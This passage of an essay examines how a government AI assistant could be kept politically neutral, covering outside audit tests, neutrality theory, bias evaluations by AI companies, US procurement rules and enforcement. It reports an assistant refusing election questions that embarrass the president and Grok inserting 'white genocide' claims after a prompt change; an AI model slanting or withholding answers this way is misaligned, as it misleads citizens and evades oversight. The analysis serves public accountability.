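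(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 59

Repeating a question only gives new information if the system generates a new answer. Half the repeats should therefore contain a harmless difference, such as a misspelling, that would usually get past a cache. Each cause would leave its own pattern:

| Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| answers and refusals mixed at random in one city within one round | a model or filter close to its threshold |
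| word-for-word repeats that stop when the wording changes slightly | cached answers |
| two distinct styles of answer, each with its own steady refusal rate | two models |
| refusals for some wordings but not others, in every round | question wording |
| every city switching between one round and the next | an edit by the operator |

To find out whether a rule favours one side, the testers would ask questions in pairs that differ only in party or name, such as "Was Bill Clinton impeached?" and "Was Donald Trump impeached?", or "Who won in 2016?" and "Who won in 2020?". Official records settle all four. Suppose the chatbot answers only one question in each of eight pairs, and always refuses the one that embarrasses the president. If the rule were even-handed, the chance of all eight refusals falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1 per cent. Under a rule against all election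 questions, the chatbot would refuse both questions in an election pair, so there would be no such mismatch.

One day of this test takes about 13,000 questions. A public website might well block that many as an attack, so testers would probably need the operator's consent, and the operator would then know when the test was running. Newsrooms could avoid both problems by running a smaller version unannounced, with a few pairs, a handful of cities and a shared log of times, but it would detect only large changes.

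Even the full test, run from outside, could date an edit only to within a couple of hours, and it couldn't show who had asked for it. To make that information available, the operator would have to log every change to the sources, model settings, system prompt and filters, with the time, the person responsible and the reason. If it wanted to keep the text secret for a while, it could immediately publish a fingerprint of each version, using a hash function like the one that protects a signed form. An auditor who later received the text could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had rewritten it.

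xAI, one of America.gov's suppliers, has already done part of this. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts online.

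## What neutrality would require

Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps only if readers have some idea of what a good instruction looks like. The obvious instruction for a state assistant is "be neutral", but the word has several meanings, and an assistant can be neutral in one sense and partial in another.

### Aim, procedure and effect

Philosophers worked out the distinctions while arguing about religion. According to Arneson's *Neutrality and Utility* (1990), a tolerant state doesn't set out to help one sect against the others. Some theorists want to extend this to every dispute about what makes a life worth living. Arneson describes their view in a later essay, *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*, and thinks the idea has failed. The liberal philosopher John Rawls kept a version of it, holding that the state shouldn't do anything intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine",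 meaning a whole outlook on life and morality, over another.

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten sorts these views using a scheme in which a state with certain intentions adopts a policy that will probably have certain effects. Neutrality of aim is about what the state wants the policy to achieve. Neutrality of procedure, which Patten calls neutrality of justification, is about the state's reasons for adopting the policy. A state breaks this rule if it adopts a policy because it judges one way of life better than another. Neutrality of effect is about who gains and loses from the policy.

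Suppose the assistant that advises the woman with the refused disability claim stops mentioning the charities that help people appeal. If the ministry did this to reduce appeals, its aim wasn't neutral. If an official did it because she looks down on people on benefits, the procedure wasn't neutral. If the team only wanted shorter answers, both the aim and the procedure were neutral, but fewer people will appeal anyway.

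So it is tempting to judge the assistant by its effects alone, but no useful assistant could pass. Suppose everyone either believes that Joe Biden won the 2020 election or doesn't, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of people on each side after the assistant answers. Anyone who joins one side leaves the other, so

Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 0

Neutrality of effect requires the answer to help both sides equally:

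Δ₁ = Δ₂

Both equations hold only if both changes are zero. The assistant could therefore answer the question only if doing so left opinion unchanged on balance. One could measure the changes against a different baseline, such as what people would believe if they had all read the National Archives' page, but anyone who disputes the answer will also dispute the baseline.

Rawls accepted that fair institutions help some outlooks spread while others dwindle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. The notes also cite Steven Wall's argument that they do so too quickly. Effects are still useful as a warning, so if a change of wording cuts appeals by 1.4 points, someone should find out why.

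Judging a policy only by its intentions doesn't work either. Patten gives the example of a government that establishes a state church because it expects the church to strengthen public respect for the law. The government's aim and reasons don't depend on whether the religion is true, yet most people would call the policy biased. Patten therefore proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, under which the state gives rival outlooks equivalent help or hindrance. This standard suits a state assistant well because outsiders can check whether it is met. For example, if the assistant fills in new claims for people, it should also fill in appeals.

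Joseph Raz, an Oxford legal philosopher, rejected the ideal that Rawls defended. Wall, his former doctoral student, explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that a state should actively promote the good of its people. On that view, a government may encourage people to stop smoking without apologising for it. Patten's answer is more modest than Rawls's. He treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he bases it on the idea that everyone should have a fair opportunity to run their own life, which is not itself a neutral value. That basis also limits neutrality. A citizen can't run her life on false information about deadlines, so the state doesn't have to treat correct and incorrect deadlines equally.

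### What the rules ask of officials

Governments long ago settled much of what neutrality requires of human staff. Britain's Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010, requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must serve the public fairly and governments of any party equally well. They may not use public resources for party purposes or "ignore inconvenient facts" when giving advice.

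Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials have to carry it out, so the Code doesn't ask them to be indifferent between the government's policy and the opposition's. A clerk can explain that the government is cutting a benefit to save money, but she can't tell the caller that the opposition would have ruined the country.

The American Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election, and from working for the success or failure of a party or candidate while on duty. The president and vice-president are exempt. The law applies to people, so a chatbot can't break it, but an employee who added praise for a candidate to the chatbot's system prompt probably could.

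Another American rule, which Congress has attached to its spending laws since 1951, bans spending on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which interprets the ban, applies it to messages that glorify an agency, are purely partisan or hide their source. In 2004 it ruled twice on how the health department had promoted a new Medicare law. It found that the department's leaflets and advertisements were legal, although they left out important points. But it found that video reports made to look like independent television news broke the ban, because viewers couldn't tell that the government had produced them. An agency may therefore defend its policy quite one-sidedly as long as people know the message comes from the government.

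The difference between explaining a policy and campaigning for it is usually a few words. An assistant explains a cut when it says "From April the limit falls to £190 a week, which the government expects to save £300 million." It campaigns for the cut when it says "From April we are cleaning up the mess we inherited." "The change will make the system fairer" could be either, depending on whether the assistant attributes the claim to the government or states it as fact.

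During the government shutdown of October 2025, the US Department of Education changed employees' automatic email replies to blame Democratic senators, without the employees' consent. Their union sued, and a federal judge ruled in November that the department had violated the employees' right to free speech. The case succeeded because the department had attributed the message to employees who objected to it. If an agency put the same message into a chatbot's answers, no employee would have that claim.

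### Testing a model for political bias

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral. Even aiming for neutrality means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance. The midpoint isn't neutral, since moderates have political views too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Language models also answer with some randomness, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer to a particular person.

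"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" draws on Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, answer a nearby question instead, present every reasonable viewpoint, or give a one-sided answer and label it as one. For a whole system, the operator can treat all users alike, match the model to each user's views, or publish the system's leanings. The eighth way is to have many different models, which competing assistants might provide.

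Fisher and colleagues rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over the information she gets. None does well on all five. Treating all users alike comes closest, failing only on control. Losing that control matters in a commercial chatbot, since many people prefer one that shares their views, but it matters little in a public office, which has never been free to give each party's voters their own version of the rules. Fisher and colleagues also warn that refusals may keep people from learning their rights, and that refusing on only one side biases the whole system.

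Companies have tried to measure neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a healthcare policy. Another model then grades the two replies on whether they are equally detailed and well argued, whether each acknowledges the other side, and whether the tested model refused.

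On the main measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Anthropic's own models 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to look even-handed. It also released the test questions and grading instructions, so others can repeat the work on newer models.

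Using a model as the judge is less worrying given that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of individual pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A state assistant that politely avoided awkward questions might therefore pass with that judge.

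OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The grader looks for language that dismisses or inflames the user's view, opinions that the model presents as its own, lopsided coverage and unjustified refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0, which fits Fisher and colleagues' argument. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, and strongly worded liberal questions led to the most bias.

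OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, though, so this figure is a poor guide to how ChatGPT handles those that are.

These tests would miss much of what could go wrong in a state assistant. OpenAI left out web search, but a state assistant's answers depend on which pages its search finds. Anthropic tested Gemini without a system prompt and Grok with xAI's own, and found that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. America.gov, which runs on later models from Google and xAI, added its own refusals to whatever balance those models had.

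The tests also look for bias between left and right, whereas a ministry's assistant is more likely to be biased towards the ministry. An auditor could adapt the method by pairing requests such as "help me prepare my appeal" and "help me withdraw my appeal", and grading the help from 0 to 100. If the gap between paired grades varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, then 300 pairs are enough to detect an average gap of about

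2.8 × 30 / √300 ≈ 4.8 points

An auditor could run the whole test in an afternoon.

### Washington decides what counts as ideology

The US government began setting its own standard in July 2025. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

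The order responds to some real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of America's Founding Fathers. Its exception for judgements that users can see is also sensible, because it lets a company comply by publishing its system prompt. If the same principles bound the government's own instructions, America.gov's critics could cite them. For example, a hidden instruction not to say who won the 2020 election would be hard to reconcile with historical accuracy.

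*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to ask AI vendors for usage policies, model documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, lists of what the filters block and the results of paired-prompt tests, and the memo suggests that models used by the public may need this extra scrutiny. It does not require agencies to publish the instructions they add themselves. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their buying rules, and the Department of Energy sent *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) to its contracting officers in May. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

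Critics' main objection is about who decides what counts as ideological. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. A Black applicant might ask a state assistant whether local offices treat Black people differently. The experiment that emailed American local offices under different names found that they do. One official could call that answer DEI, while another could defend it by pointing out that the order also condemns "suppression or distortion of factual information about race". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

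The General Services Administration (GSA) has spent 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped an earlier mention of DEI as a dogma and required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating its contract. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations still asked GSA to remove the principles. They argued that the government would be testing models against terms it hadn't defined, which would let any administration pressure developers to suit its politics. According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), a coalition of contractors had a more practical complaint, that companies supplying other firms' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee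 model neutrality".

GSA conceded much of this. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots and assistants, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" from vendors towards accuracy and objectivity, and it no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem.

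There is no sign that anyone has used these powers to punish an embarrassing answer. But GSA also runs America.gov, so one agency buys the models, writes the test for bias and operates the assistant. Vendors must tell GSA within seven days about changes that materially increase bias, but GSA has no duty to tell the public about its own changes.

### Six norms and four hard cases

The rules for officials suggest standards that an assistant could follow without anyone having to define ideology. The table applies six of these standards to four awkward requests.

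| Norm | Who won the election? | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should I accept the department's offer? | Can I sue the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State what official records show, whoever it embarrasses | gives the certified count | repeats the health agency's page, even if a minister has changed it | gives the share of appeals that succeed | gives the deadline and the form |
| Refuse by topic, never by whom the answer hurts | answers for every election or for none | may decline to diagnose anyone | may decline to say "accept" or "refuse" | may decline to predict who would win |
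| Mention entitlements and appeals, even when they cost the state money | says how to vote, if asked | says which vaccines are free | explains how to continue the appeal | explains how to claim |
| Give the same answer to everyone in the same position | same result in every state | same advice for the same age and health | same options for weak and strong cases | same help for first-time and frequent complainants |
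| Say when a claim is government policy | not needed for a count | marks the recommendation as the government's | says that the offer comes from the other side in the dispute | says that the agency would be the defendant |
| Publish instructions and changes to them | shows any filter on elections | shows when the guidance changed | shows any instruction to encourage settlement | shows any instruction on legal questions |

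The election is the easiest case, but even there two norms conflict. The first calls for giving the National Archives' tally, since it is an official record. The second allows the operator to exclude elections altogether. An operator could reasonably argue that a site for passports and pensions shouldn't judge political disputes, and that a president has less reason to interfere with an assistant that never discusses him. But America.gov offers official information as well as services, and declining to give the official result helps those who dispute it.

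A published rule against answering any election question would be acceptable, if unhelpful, but the refusals of 30 September don't fit such a rule. Lotz also got a refusal when she asked where Barack Obama was born. That question is about a former president's biography, and it matters because Trump spent years suggesting that Obama was not born in Hawaii. A rule limiting the system to questions about public services would still cover this refusal.

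An assistant that faithfully repeats official information can mislead people, as it would if it gave parents the US government's current text on vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote a page that had stated plainly that vaccines don't cause autism. The page now says that this claim isn't based on evidence, because studies haven't ruled out a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had promoted the idea of a link for years, said he had ordered the change. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children had found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

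One remedy is to separate records of events, such as a vote count or a birth, from an agency's judgement about evidence. The assistant would present the judgement as the agency's view and add any disagreement from medical associations. Defenders of the agency can reply that voters elected the government, not the medical associations, and that helpline clerks may not replace official advice with their own. Someone would also have to choose which outside bodies count, which reopens the argument about who decides.

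A more mechanical rule avoids part of that argument. Whenever official guidance has changed recently, the assistant gives the date of the change and shows the earlier text alongside the new one. Nobody has to judge which version is right, and a parent can see that the advice changed. The drawback is that health agencies also change their advice for good reasons, and readers may trust a sound correction less when they see what it replaced. That seems acceptable, since the assistant would otherwise hide bad changes as well as good ones.

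The settlement offer is a real practice in Britain. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions used to phone disabled people who were waiting for a tribunal and offer them less than they might have won. The department revised its guidance in 2021 after a claimant brought a legal challenge. Suppose the woman with the refused claim gets such a call. The department offers £75 a week, and she thinks that a tribunal would give her either £115 or nothing. With the two-in-three success rate, going to the hearing is worth on average

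⅔ × £115 ≈ £77 a week

That is almost the same as the offer, and she would have to wait months for it. An offer that saves the state money can still be a good one for her.

The calculation leaves out an option that many claimants don't know about. If the department improves its decision before the hearing, the appeal lapses, but she can appeal against the new decision. She could have £75 a week now and still ask a tribunal for more, although the tribunal could also decide that she should get less. The third norm is meant to prevent an assistant from presenting the choice as "accept or go to the hearing", which would describe both options accurately but omit the one that costs the state most.

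Officials might object that an assistant that keeps mentioning appeals will send people to hearings they'll lose, which is stressful for them and expensive for everyone else. The two-in-three figure also comes from cases that reached a hearing, and her case may be weaker. Both points are fair, and the assistant can make them as long as it also mentions the new appeal and the free advisers. It shouldn't tell her which option to take, because it belongs to the other side in the dispute and can't be loyal to her the way her own adviser would be.

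A lawsuit against the agency tests the second norm. Under American law, a veteran injured by a surgeon at a government hospital generally has two years to file a claim with the agency, which he must do before he can sue. The claim must name an exact sum, and he normally can't sue for more than that. If the agency denies the claim, he has six months to sue.

If an operator programmed the assistant to refuse all legal questions, only the agency's opponents would lose anything, because the agency has its own lawyers. Yet the refusal seems to meet the norm, since it goes by topic and applies to everyone alike. The norm therefore also needs to bar operators from excluding any topic on which the state is one of the parties.

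The assistant can be neutral without assessing a person's case. It could explain the procedure to anyone who asks and refuse to predict the outcome, so that it never says "you have a strong case" or "you would probably lose". An agency has good reason not to let software guess whether someone is guilty, because that person's lawyer would read the guess out in court. The assistant should also tell the person that the agency may be able to read the conversation.

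The fourth norm needs a definition of "the same position". If *x* stands for the facts that the law treats as relevant and *z* for everything else about a person, such as her politics or how often she complains, the answer *A* should satisfy

*A*(*x*, *z*) ≈ *A*(*x*, *z*′)

for any *z* and *z*′. Fisher and colleagues write their condition for treating users alike in much the same way. The sign is ≈ because the wording can differ. Someone still learning English may need shorter sentences, but she should get the same deadline and the same options.

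This norm conflicts with the best method for detecting steering, a permanent comparison group. Its members are in the same position as everyone else but get the plain official page instead of the assistant's answer. Supporters of the method can reply that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of ending up in the group and that the page is correct, but the method would be harder to justify to someone who missed a deadline because the page confused her. One compromise is to leave out questions with a deadline in the next few weeks, though the comparison would then provide less information about appeals.

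Some people oppose publishing the assistant's instructions because they fear that others will use them to get around the filters. That fear is reasonable for rules that stop attacks and fraud, but much less so for rules about what the assistant says on elections, appeals or lawsuits. Anthropic already publishes the system prompt of its Claude app. The operator could publish all the content rules immediately and show the security rules only to an auditor.

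### Who could enforce them

An ombudsman can investigate individual complaints, which would suit the man who was wrongly told by an assistant that he couldn't sue. But people won't complain if they never learn that the assistant left something out. The British government can also ignore an ombudsman's recommendation, as it did when it refused to compensate the women affected by the pension change.

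Auditors can act without a complaint, as those in Canada and New York showed. National audit offices usually report to parliament instead of to ministers, and they could run paired tests every week and publish the scores. They can't order anyone to change an answer, but public criticism sometimes works without legal power. In 2017 the head of the UK Statistics Authority wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that his claim about £350 million a week for the European Union was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson didn't withdraw the claim, but journalists and opponents have quoted the letter ever since.

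Courts can give orders, but only when someone brings a claim under a legal rule. The American order on unbiased AI states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The First Amendment doesn't help much either, because judges let the government take sides in its own speech. The Office of Special Counsel enforces the Hatch Act, but the president dismissed the office's head in February 2025. Germany's constitutional court went further in 1977, when it ruled that the federal government had broken the constitution by paying for advertisements that favoured the governing parties before an election, but the ruling came five months after the vote.

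Parliaments can put the norms into law and make funding depend on them, as Congress did with its limits on propaganda. A short clause could withhold funding from any state assistant whose operator doesn't publish its changes and give auditors access. But the majority parties often benefit from what the assistant leaves out, so such a clause has the best chance of passing before an election whose result nobody can predict.

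All of these bodies take months to act, while America.gov's answers on the 2020 election changed and changed back within about 30 hours. Only someone inside the operation could have objected in time. Britain's Code lets a civil servant who receives an improper instruction complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. But it protects only civil servants, and governments now build their assistants with engineers from private companies. A contract could extend the same duty and right of complaint to anyone who can edit the system prompt.
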